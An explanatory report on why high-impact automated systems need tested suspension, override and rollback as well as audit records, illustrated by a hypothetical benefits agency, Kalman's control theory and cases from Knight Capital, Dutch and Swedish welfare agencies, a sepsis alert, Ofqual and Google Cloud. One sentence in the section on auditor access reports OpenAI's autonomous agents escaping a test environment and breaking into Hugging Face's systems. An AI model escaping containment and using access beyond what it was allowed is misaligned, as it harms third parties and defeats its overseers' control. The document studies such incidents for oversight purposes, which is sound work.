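# Controllability and auditability: why high-impact AI systems need tested suspension, override and rollback

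## What is the difference between auditing an automated system and controlling it?

Governments, banks, hospitals and employers use automated systems, many built on artificial intelligence (AI), to make or prepare decisions about people. Auditing such a system means reconstructing its decisions afterwards and checking them. Controlling it means being able to step in while it runs to stop it, correct it or go back to what came before it. An organisation can be able to audit a system but not control it, so the European Union's AI Act lists record-keeping and a means of stopping the system as separate requirements.

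At a hypothetical benefits agency, a model decides 4,000 claims each working day and gets about 2% of them wrong, or 80 a day. For every claim, the agency stores the applicant's data, the model version, its output and the letter sent, so an auditor can replay any decision months later and see why the model made it. However, nobody at the agency can switch the model off, because the software that receives claims can only send them to the model, and no official has permission to change that. If an auditor found on a Monday that the model misreads a certain kind of payslip, the agency would know the cause of the error and could name the people it had harmed, but it could not stop the model from making the same error on Tuesday.

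### The terms

The agency's model is a high-impact system, meaning an automated system whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or livelihood. United States federal policy uses a very similar test, and presumes that a system meets it if its output is a principal basis for granting or refusing important federal benefits. Because the test concerns the output's role in the decision, a system that meets it is still high-impact even if a person signs the final decision.

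A system is auditable if someone can reconstruct and check its decisions, and their causes, afterwards. The agency's replay facility makes its system auditable. Monitoring means watching a system's inputs, outputs or state while it runs, for instance on a screen that shows this morning's refusal rate. A system is controllable if a person or another system can intervene while it is running and bring it to a chosen state in time. The agency has almost no control of this kind. Staff who did would need terms for the different ways of intervening and for the arrangements that make an intervention tolerable.

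| Term | Meaning | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Stopping all or part of a system for a time, with the intention of deciding later whether to restart it | Managers take housing claims away from the model on Monday and decide on Friday whether to give them back |
| Override | Replacing the system's decision in a single case while the system keeps running | A caseworker turns one refusal into an approval before the letter goes out |
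| Rollback | Returning a system to an earlier version or state | Engineers reinstall last month's model after an update raises the error rate |
| Deactivation | Taking a system out of service, whether for a time or for good | The agency retires the model |
| Fallback | The way a service continues when its AI component is off: an older model, fixed rules, another supplier or staff | Caseworkers decide the most urgent claims by hand |
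| Safe state | The condition that a stopped system must reach so that stopping does not itself cause serious harm | Benefits already in payment continue while new claims wait |
| Work in progress | Cases, messages, payments or tasks that the system has begun but not finished when it stops | Claims that the model has decided but for which no letter has left the building |
| Trigger | The evidence or threshold, set in advance, that justifies a stop | An error rate above an agreed figure in the weekly sample |
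| Impact tolerance | The most disruption to a service that an organisation has decided it can accept, in time, volume or error | A limit on the number of days an urgent claim may wait |

Some of these interventions overlap. Every suspension is also a deactivation, but one after which someone still has to decide whether to restart the system. An override changes individual decisions, so caseworkers would first have to find the day's 80 wrong decisions among 4,000, whereas a rollback changes every decision from that moment on. Neither override nor rollback repairs the refusals that claimants have already received. All four interventions and the fallback are resilience controls, meaning measures that limit how long or how far a failure disrupts a service. Better training data would be a different kind of measure, because it makes the failure less likely.

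### Observation, handover and oversight

Seeing what a system does is one part of controlling it. The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in the functioning of an AI system. The controller may be an authorised person or another external agent, such as a supervising program. To be controllable, the system must be able to show the controller its state, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions to move from one state to another.

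The benefits agency more than satisfies the first condition but fails the second. Its model has no control point, which is the specification's term for a part of the interface where someone can apply a control. A control point can be a software function, a physical switch or a component that receives signals. The specification also defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for, or execute, feasible instructions. The causes it lists include breakdowns such as broken communications and exhausted resources, but read literally, the definition also covers the agency's model even when its servers are working. The model has never been able to receive instructions because nobody built a way to send them, and it is hard to call its state safe when it makes 80 wrong decisions a day.

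The agency would need more than a switch, because ISO/IEC distinguish taking control of a system from using that control. In a transfer of control, one agent releases control points and another takes them over, and the system's behaviour need not change at that moment. Both agents can be uncertain during the transfer. Suppose the agency had a switch and a duty manager used it at eleven in the morning. Several hundred claims might then have a decision but no letter. If the caseworkers assume that the software will still send the letters, but it has stopped, nobody sends them. If the software does send them and the caseworkers decide the same claims again, some people receive two contradictory letters.

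Control also has a cost, which the specification counts as the resources spent plus the external effects of the intervention. For the agency, the largest item is the 4,000 claims that somebody else must decide on each day of full suspension. Suspension spares about 80 people a day a wrong decision, so about 50 claims must be decided another way for every error avoided. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful the errors are and how good the fallback is. If the fallback also had a 2% error rate, suspension would not reduce the number of errors. The specification treats the effectiveness of control as something engineers can test and includes a clause on verification and validation for that purpose.

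ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which implies that the two are different. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them by timing and level. It uses "control" for operational measures that engineers build in or operators carry out, before or during operation. Oversight happens after the event, at the level of policy and governance, or both. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight serves to detect them, correct them, or give managers a reason to avoid the next one. A caseworker who changes a refusal before the letter is sent is exercising control. An appeal panel that reverses the same refusal six weeks later is exercising oversight, but by then the claimant has gone six weeks without money.

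They argue that oversight can prevent harm only where control already exists. In their example of anomaly detection, software alerts a person, who then intervenes. If the agency had an alarm on its refusal rate, nobody in the office could act on it. They accept that correction after the fact is sometimes enough, as when a bank discovers a fraud late but can still reverse the transaction at an acceptable cost. This works less well for benefits, because the agency can pay arrears but cannot give back a tenancy that the claimant lost in the meantime.

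Correcting errors after the fact also depends on finding them. Manheim and Homewood point out that an audit of logs works only if the auditors can tell what went wrong, and that human reviewers are far from perfect at this. The agency's 80 daily errors are not marked as errors. A random sample of 100 decisions would contain about two of them, and the reviewer would still have to recognise them. The replay facility is very useful for finding out why the model refused a claim, but somebody must first identify the right claim to examine.

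The distinction between the two concepts depends on where one sets the system's boundary. A human inspector at the end of a production line can count as someone who oversees the machine from outside and rejects its bad output, or as a control step within a system that includes both the machine and the inspector. Manheim and Homewood regard this as a management decision that affects how the organisation runs and documents the system.

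Usage varies a good deal beyond this. Cullen and Brennan's 2017 review of writing on company boards, cited by Manheim and Homewood, found that some definitions treat control, monitoring and oversight as synonyms. Even within ISO/IEC documents, "control" sometimes means reducing a risk and sometimes operating equipment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly still, for the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It finds engineering definitions too narrow because so much of the world is not engineered; a schoolteacher, for example, can control a class without any physical mechanism.

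By that measure, the agency is in control if it pays the right people, and a switch on the model is only one way to achieve that. This broad sense of control has some merit, because an agency with a switch but no fallback would lose control of its service as soon as it used the switch. But it also covers an agency that meets its goals for years with a model it cannot stop, simply because the model happens to work well. The narrower sense, the ability to intervene in the running system, identifies what that agency would lack if the model went wrong.

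### The formal distinction

Rudolf Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960) gave control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, an exact version of this distinction. Kalman called a system completely controllable if, from every state, some sequence of inputs brings it to zero in a finite time. He called it completely observable if measurements of its output over a finite time are enough to work out its state. Observability is a fair stand-in for auditability because it concerns what can be recovered from a record.

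For a linear system that moves in steps, two equations describe everything:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

Here x(k) is the state at step k, a list of n numbers. The input u(k) is what an operator can change, and the output y(k) is what an operator can read. The matrix A describes how the state changes without input, B how the input enters the state, and C which combination of the state appears in the output. Both properties can be tested using the rank of a matrix, which is its number of independent rows or columns. The system is controllable if the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, and observable if the matrix with the rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

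The first test does not involve C, and the second does not involve B. *Categories in control* (2016) compares the tests and likewise notes that controllability does not depend on the output, nor observability on the input. Adding sensors or improving logs therefore cannot make an uncontrollable system controllable. Kalman did prove that the two properties are closely linked by the principle of duality, which states that a system is controllable exactly when its "dual" is observable. The dual is a different system, however, with inputs and outputs exchanged and time reversed, and any single system can have one property without the other.

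For example, suppose a system has two quantities, each measuring a deviation from a normal level. Without input, the first grows by 20% at every step and the second shrinks by half. The input affects only the second, and the only output is their sum. In matrix form, A = diag(1.2, 0.5), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1).

The system is fully observable because the rows C = (1, 1) and CA = (1.2, 0.5) are not multiples of each other, so the rank is 2. Two readings are therefore enough to recover the starting state. Suppose the quantities start at 100 and 40, with no input. The first reading is 140, and the second is 120 + 20, which is also 140. An analyst who subtracts half the first reading from the second and divides by 0.7 gets (140 − 70) / 0.7 = 100, the exact starting value of the first quantity. Subtracting that from the first reading gives 40, the starting value of the second, so the analyst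 can recover both quantities even though the displayed figure has not changed.

For controllability, the columns are B = (0, 1) and AB = (0, 0.5). They point in the same direction, so the rank is 1, but controllability requires a rank of 2. The operator can calculate in advance that the first quantity will go from 100 to 120, to 144, and to about 619 after ten steps, but can't change any of these values.

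The operator may not notice that the input cannot control the first quantity. The input can set the second quantity to any value within one step, so it can hold the sum at 140 indefinitely. After ten steps, the second quantity is about −479 and the first is about 619, but the display still shows 140. Kalman described a similar system, in which the input controls the sum of two variables but cannot affect another combination of them. The agency could accidentally hide a similar problem if it kept its overall refusal rate steady by being lenient on simple claims while wrongful refusals of complicated ones kept rising.

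Some tests would also miss the problem. Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) proved that every linear system splits into four parts: controllable and observable, controllable but unobservable, observable but uncontrollable, and neither. An experiment that starts the system at rest, feeds it inputs and records the response identifies only the part that is both controllable and observable. In the small case, the first quantity would start at zero and stay there. The tester would see one well-behaved quantity that halves at every step, and would pass the system.

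Changing B would fix this. If the input also reached the first quantity, so that B = (1, 1), the rank would be 2, and two inputs of about −191 and +86 would bring both quantities from 100 and 40 to zero.

Passing the rank test is still a weak guarantee, because the test doesn't measure how strong the inputs must be. Kalman noted that when the input is capped, an operator can bring a growing quantity back only from within a limited range. Suppose the input does reach the first quantity, which grows by 20% per step, but can remove at most 10 per step. At a level of 40, the quantity grows by 8 per step, and the operator can force it down. If the operator does nothing for two steps, it reaches 57.6 and grows by more than 11 per step, so no permitted input can bring it back. The point of no return is 50, where growth equals the most the input can remove. This is why the definition of controllability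 has to include the words "in time". In 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour while its staff were still looking for the fault.

The analogy with control theory applies only to the machine itself. The theory covers which states an input can reach, but not whether the duty manager has the authority to send that input, whether anyone who knows the procedure is at work on a Sunday, or whether the law lets the agency hold back decisions while it investigates. ISO/IEC likewise describe what a controller needs but do not specify who the controller is. The theory also assumes that somebody knows the matrices A and B. Manheim and Homewood stress that control theory relies on a known system with sufficient feedback, and they doubt that one can design adequate controls where the context shifts or the system's scope of action has no limits.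 It would therefore be a mistake to compute a rank for a benefits agency. However, the two properties are still independent in that setting, and better records still cannot make up for a missing input.

A system can be controllable without being auditable, even though the specification requires a controllable system to be able to show its state. A controller needs to see the current state, while an auditor needs a record of past states. An agency could have a live screen and a switch that works within minutes but store no inputs, and so be unable to find the people wronged by the model's decisions before it was stopped. A system can therefore have both properties, either one alone, or neither.

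| | Controllable | Not controllable |
|---|---|---|
| Auditable | The agency stores every decision, and a duty manager can move new claims from the model to caseworkers within the hour | The agency as it stands: staff can replay any of the day's 4,000 decisions and cannot prevent the next one |
| Not auditable | A duty manager can stop the model at once, but the agency has kept no inputs and cannot tell which past refusals were wrong | A supplier's model runs inside the claims software with no log and no switch, and the agency learns of errors only from complaints |

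## Why is a complete record of decisions not enough?

The number of wrong decisions that the benefits agency sends out before somebody stops its model depends on how fast the model produces them and on how long the agency takes to notice the fault, decide on a stop and make the stop take effect:

harm = rate of harmful decisions × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect)

Suppose the agency needs 30 working days to detect a fault, its managers need 10 more to agree to stop the model, and its engineers need another 5 to switch it off. At 80 wrong decisions a day, the total is 80 × (30 + 10 + 5) = 3,600.

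Better records shorten only the time it takes to detect a fault. They are still the best place for this agency to begin, because 2,400 of the 3,600 errors occur in the 30 days before detection. If a weekly audit cut detection to 5 days, the total would fall to 1,600. But 1,200 of those errors would occur in the 15 days after the agency found the fault, and even instant detection would not prevent them.

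The formula treats every error as equally harmful and ignores how long people live with each one. As the delay before the stop grows, total waiting time grows faster than the number of errors. If all 80 daily errors are wrongful refusals and the agency pays none of these claimants until the stop, they wait a total of about 80 × 45² / 2 = 81,000 working days. Halving the delay would halve the number of wrongful refusals but cut the total wait to about a quarter.

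### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In electronic trading, the same delays last minutes. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a botched software update. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the American securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the failure in detail. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

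Knight's order router took in customers' orders and sent smaller orders to exchanges to fill them. Its servers still held a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the software and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, engineers preparing for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on. A technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

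Between about 8:01 on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders after it had filled the original ones. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others short, meaning without owning them.

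Knight's staff had plenty of information, including the emails, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff also saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no automatic alarm and lagged when volumes were high. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these had come from. Checking whether the router was available would not have revealed the problem.

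Knight had been much less clear about who could act. It had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight also had not connected the account's limit to the router, although it knew how to, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

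The technology team therefore looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, and without the new code, incoming orders activated it there as well. The rollback would have been sensible if the new code had been at fault, but instead it raised the rate of harm, which is constant in the formula above. Staff could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause, but they needed to know it to choose a safe version to return to.

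Knight also had no incident procedures for its staff to rehearse. It had run a disaster recovery test one weekend in October 2011, but a trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but it did not examine whether it could block erroneous orders from its other systems. In its first compliance assessment, Knight mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

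The failure cost about $10 million a minute on average. Senior staff saw the positions growing from the opening, so they seem to have spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the problem and finding a way to stop it. Better monitoring could still have helped. The SEC believed that a second check of the installation, or a procedure for acting on the emails, could have prevented the failure. Knight's trading records were complete enough for investigators to count the emails and customer orders more than a year later, but the records did not shorten the failure. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

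### What auditors can find

Knight's losses would have become obvious within a day whatever its staff did, but a model that treats one group worse than another can run for years unnoticed, because no single case reveals the pattern. Suppose 400 of the benefits agency's 4,000 daily claims come from part-time workers, and the model gets 8% of these wrong but only 1.33% of the rest. It still makes 80 errors a day, but 32 of them are in the tenth of claims that come from part-time workers. A caseworker who corrects one refusal sees an ordinary mistake. Only by comparing the two groups can an auditor see that the model is six times as likely to get a part-time worker's claim wrong.

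DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a risk score of this kind from 2012 to 2023 to choose which students to check for fraud. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the score used three apparently neutral facts: a student's type of education, age and distance from the parental home. The score contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background. This went unnoticed for over ten years, during which DUO scored more than 350,000 students. Even a complete record of the scores would not have included migration background, so the auditors needed aggregated figures from the national statistics office to establish the link.

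Once the allegations were public, the decision to stop came quickly. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, commissioned an investigation and halted the algorithm. In the formula's terms, nearly all of the delay was in detection, where auditing can help most. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes other outside audits that exposed faults, including the Gender Shades study, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis systems on a diverse set of faces and found severe differences in accuracy.

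Records also make appeals and compensation possible, as Australia found after its unlawful Robodebt scheme. In the Dutch case, the government has offered €2,000 each to about 10,000 students whom DUO fined or made to repay grants, and €500 each to about 12,000 whom inspectors visited without financial consequences. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* also describes an earlier group, from pilot checks DUO ran between 2009 and 2012. DUO visited about 4,000 students at home and is believed to have cut the grants of about 1,000 of them. Because this group is poorly documented, its members must come forward themselves to have any chance of compensation.

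The argument that audits deter misconduct has weaker support. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) cites international surveys of tax compliance in which a fixed and vetted audit method was among the most effective ways to persuade companies to respect the results and pay in full. Managers of an automated system might plausibly react similarly, but many auditors of algorithms have no power to demand anything, unlike a tax authority, which can demand payment.

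Raji and colleagues mainly propose internal audits before launch. The auditors assemble a file that lets others reconstruct the key decisions made during development, and their findings can lead managers to abandon a project. In the paper's invented example, the company might stall or cancel a tool that screens reports of child abuse. Such an audit reduces the rate of harm, possibly to zero, rather than the time taken to detect it. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and warn that their audits could become reputation management.

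Records are also needed to limit a stop to the faulty cases and to restart the system safely. If complaints at the benefits agency doubled and it had kept no inputs, its managers could not tell whether the model had gone wrong or the claims had changed. They might send all 4,000 daily claims to caseworkers when the fault affected only the 200 with a certain kind of payslip. Engineers also need the stored claims to test the repaired model on cases it previously got wrong before it decides real claims again. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a similar check for companies that use AI to do AI research. When an audit leads to restrictions, the company must fix the problem, and the restrictions end only after auditors have verified the repair. The company's engineering and research leaders, however, remain responsible for enforcing the restrictions.

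### When the finding changes nothing

Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) is an early and influential criticism of the idea that seeing into a system is enough to govern it. It lists ten limits of transparency, including that disclosure may have no effect on those who hold power over the system. Something close to this happened in Sweden, where the Social Insurance Agency used a machine learning system, which Computer Weekly dates to 2013, to select benefit claimants for investigation.

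In 2018 ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency, concluded that the model did not ensure equal treatment. The agency rejected the conclusion and questioned the method. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes how journalists later obtained the inspectorate's data on 6,129 people investigated in 2017 over a benefit for parents of sick children. The agency had chosen 1,047 of them at random, so the journalists could compare this group with the people the model had picked. Women made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women. It was close to 2.5 times as likely to select people with a foreign background as other people. The agency replied that this was no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision.

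The agency did not stop using the model until the summer of 2025. Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry in June, according to the decision that closed it, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). The agency replied on 5 September that it had withdrawn the model a little over a month earlier. IMY gave no reason for the withdrawal and did not rule on whether the system had been lawful, so it is uncertain what persuaded the agency. It is also uncertain how far the disparities of 2017 persisted, because the agency has refused to publish later tests. Measured from the inspectorate's report, detection took about five years and the decision to stop using the model took about seven.

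The agency and its inspectorate disagreed partly over the threshold for failure, so more data would not have settled their dispute. After the inspectorate's report, the agency designed its own fairness test. Lighthouse Reports calculated that a model could pass the test's first step while selecting nearly four times as many women as men. Under this test, the 2017 data would have required no change to the model. Riksrevisionen, Sweden's national audit office, has recommended that the agency and six others periodically examine the risk of ethnic discrimination in their decisions and address it. Regular examinations would help the agencies detect problems sooner, but the agencies would still decide whether to act on the findings.

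Some audits never produce a finding that could justify limiting a system's use. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied five audits of software that American forensic laboratories use to compare DNA from crime scenes with a suspect's profile. Under the relevant standard, auditors are meant to restrict the software's use where they observe failures. All five audits could be read as compliant, but none set such a limit, and the auditors avoided describing errors as failures. Jin and colleagues blame undefined terms and vague verbs such as "consider", which let a laboratory comply with little or no testing.

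Courts can enforce such boundaries. In two federal cases that Jin and colleagues cite, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories had validated. The judges had the authority to enforce that limit, but they would have had much less to act on if the audit had not supplied one.

Auditors also depend on what the organisation lets them see. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public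 information from their report.

Goyal and colleagues tested how much such restrictions matter by simulating audits with different amounts of data, computing power and access to a model's internal workings. Access mattered less than data and computing power for estimating how differently small classifiers treated two groups, but it was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported the model's answer to a different input. An outside auditor with enough queries might therefore find the benefits agency's bias against part-time workers without seeing inside its model, but might miss a falsified record. Most of the tests used small, artificial models, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a working agency.

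### Which parts of control depend on records

At the benefits agency, the need for records varies a good deal from one task to the next.

| Task | Need for records | What else the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a sudden, large failure | Low: a live display or a rush of complaints may be enough | Somebody whose job is to watch and respond |
| Noticing that the model treats one group worse | High, including data on who belongs to the group | An agreed threshold for unequal treatment |
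| Deciding to stop | Moderate: managers need evidence, but not a full explanation | A trigger and a person with authority to act on it |
| Stopping all new decisions | None | A working switch and permission to use it |
| Stopping only the affected claims | High: staff must know which claims the fault affects | A way to send those claims elsewhere |
| Rolling back to an earlier version | High: engineers must know what is installed and which version was safe | A stored version that still works with the current software |
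| Deciding urgent claims during the stop | Moderate: caseworkers need the claim files, but no history of the model | Trained staff and time |
| Correcting past decisions | High | Legal power and money to pay arrears |
| Restarting | High: engineers need past errors to test the repair | Somebody entitled to refuse the restart |

A full stop is the only intervention the agency could carry out with no records, and it is the one Knight's staff needed most urgently. It is crude because it also halts correct decisions. With better records, the agency can stop the model more narrowly and safely restart it sooner.

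The agency would therefore gain from improving both its records and its ability to stop the model. If it agreed on a trigger in advance and installed a switch, it might decide within one day and stop the model within the hour. If detection still took 30 days, the total would fall from 3,600 wrong decisions to about 2,480. Better records alone would cut detection to 5 days and the total to 1,600. With both improvements, the agency would make about 480 wrong decisions.

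## When has switching a system off protected the service around it?

The benefits agency exists to pay claimants, and its model is only one way of deciding whom to pay. If the model fails, the agency can do without it for a while, as long as something else decides the claims. Deactivation is therefore a resilience control, because managers give up a component to keep the service it supports. Similarly, a fuse cuts power to one faulty circuit and leaves the lights on in the rest of the house.

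Switching off a faulty model can replace its errors with delays that do more harm. Suppose an update raises the model's error rate from 2% to 20%, so it gets 800 of the day's 4,000 claims wrong. The agency's caseworkers can decide 1,000 claims a day and get 3% of them wrong. If managers switch the model off, wrong decisions fall from 800 a day to 30, but 3,000 claimants a day get no decision. Switching off protects the service only if those delays do less harm than the 770 errors it prevents. That is likely if the caseworkers take urgent claims first, and less likely if they work in order of arrival.

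The answer also depends on whose service is meant. For a company that pays for access to a particular AI model, the model may be the service, so when the supplier switches it off, the company simply has an outage. Both views are relevant to four shutdowns between 2020 and 2026, at a hospital, an exams regulator, a cloud computing company and an AI developer.

### A hospital's sepsis alert, April 2020

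Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that hospitals try to catch within hours. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a medical records software company, to score each patient from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. A score of 6 or more set off an alert. In spring 2020 the hospital began to admit COVID-19 patients, who could have a fever without bacterial sepsis. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes the case as an extreme example of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives in use.

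Nurses were the first to notice the problem, reporting a rise in alerts to levels that "felt untenable", according to Piatek in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital's committee for clinical AI, headed by Karandeep Singh, then turned the alerts off. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, report that this happened between three and four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 admission. They do not say when the first complaints came in, so it is unclear how long it took to notice the problem and how long to decide what to do.

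Wong and colleagues counted alerts across four American health systems. Between the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The study did not test whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may well have been correct. However, even correct alerts can disrupt care when there are too few staff to answer them. The committee therefore had a reason to switch the alerts off to protect the nurses' attention, even if the model was working as its makers intended.

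The service continued because doctors and nurses had been looking for sepsis themselves all along, and the shutdown removed a prompt rather than a step in treatment. An evaluation on the hospital's own patients from 2018 and 2019 gives some idea of what they lost. According to a summary by NHLBI, the American government's heart and lung research institute, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis (67%) while sending alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* adds that the model caught cases clinicians had missed in only 7% of patients with sepsis. That is still about 180 hospitalisations in ten months, which matters because sepsis can be fatal.

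The true loss may have been smaller. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later finding that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before patients were tested or treated. Much of its apparent skill seems to have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Neither Finlayson's group nor Wong's reports what happened to sepsis patients while the alerts were off, so the loss remains an estimate based on other years.

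The restart is the least documented part of the case. Wong and colleagues write that the hospital "paused" the alerts, while Finlayson and colleagues write that it decommissioned the model. Neither group states a condition for turning the system back on. Singh later described the alert threshold to Piatek in the present tense, which suggests that the alerts returned.

### England's exam grades, August 2020

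England's exams regulator, Ofqual, switched off a system in the same year, with far more public attention. The government had cancelled the summer's exams because of the pandemic. For each subject, schools submitted the grade that teachers thought each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the students. For larger classes, Ofqual's model did not use the teachers' grades. It used the school's past results and its students' earlier attainment to calculate how many of each grade the school should receive, then assigned the grades in rank order. A very good student at a school with poor past results could miss the top grade because the model had allotted the school none.

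When students in England received their A-level results on 13 August, about 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. A-levels largely decide who goes to which university, and students protested in the streets. Ministers in Scotland had already abandoned a similar model on 11 August. On 17 August, Ofqual and the government agreed to give each student the teachers' grade, or the model's where that was higher.

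They could act within days because they already had the teachers' grades to fall back on. Schools had submitted these months earlier as part of the data for the standardisation exercise. Younger students, whose GCSE results were due on 20 August, received their grades on the new basis from the start.

The change caused considerable problems. In 2019 about 25% of A-level entries in England had received an A or A*, the two highest grades. The model would have raised this to about 28%, but under the new rule it rose to about 38%. Universities had already given out places based on the first set of results. UCAS, the national admissions service, estimated that about 15,000 students rejected by their first-choice university now met its conditions. The government lifted its cap on student numbers, but popular courses still had limited laboratory places, and some universities asked students to wait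 a year.

It is hard to say whether the teachers' grades were more accurate than the model's, because no student sat the exams. Teachers as a group clearly graded more generously than examiners had. Withdrawing the model gave students grades that they and the public would accept, in time for most of them to start university that autumn. It also moved part of the harm from students the model had marked down to those who had to defer, and to applicants from earlier years who were competing with less generous grades.

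Ofqual took four days to switch the model off and never restarted it. Teachers decided the grades again in 2021, when the share of A and A* grades reached about 44%. Exams came back in 2022, but grades didn't return to roughly their old level until 2023, three years after the switch-off.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google rents computing services to other companies, whose software uses them by sending requests. A program named Service Control checks that each request has permission and stays within the customer's quota. It is ordinary software rather than AI, but its failure is unusually well documented, and Google had prepared a switch for the part that failed. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from the booking software company Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report in full.

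On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. It released the code region by region, but the faulty part could run only after a certain kind of policy change, so it never ran during the gradual release. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a change of that kind arrived with some fields blank. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control tried to read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

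Google's reliability engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. The new check had a "red button", Google's term for a switch that turns off that one part of the program. The button was ready for release about 25 minutes after the problem began and had reached every region within 40. Even with a switch designed in advance, making it take effect took about 30 of the 40 minutes. Google gave up very little by switching the check off, because Service Control could handle requests without it, as it had until two weeks earlier.

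The causal link between the switch and the recovery is stronger here than in the other three cases, because recovery began when the rollout finished, starting in the smaller regions. Staff at Knight Capital had no switch this narrow.

Google says that it had not put the new code behind a second safeguard, a feature flag, which lets engineers turn on a function for a few projects at a time. It says a flag would have exposed the fault in testing. That would have made the outage less likely, whereas the red button could only shorten it. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) finds it odd that the code had a red button but no feature flag, since in its author's experience engineers usually build such off-switches on top of feature flags.

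The restart then caused another failure. In large regions, especially us-central1, many copies of Service Control started at once and overloaded the database they all relied on. Google had not built in the usual remedy, which is to make each copy wait a random interval before retrying and to lengthen that interval after each failed attempt. Its engineers had to slow the restarts by hand and send some of the load to other databases. Us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, four times as long as the switch-off. Some products then took up to another hour to clear their backlogs, according to Google's preliminary notice, which is reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*.

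Google's customers had no red button of their own. One of them, Ventrata, posted its first notice 42 minutes after the faulty change, about when Google finished rolling out the switch. Over the next few hours it reported that some web orders and payments might not be going through, and that it was monitoring the situation while Google worked on a fix. It mentioned no alternative supplier, and declared its services fully restored after four hours. The identity-verification company Persona also went down (*Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues*, 2025). Google took about an hour to tell customers anything, because the outage had also disabled its status page. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too, so they could not see what was happening to their own business.

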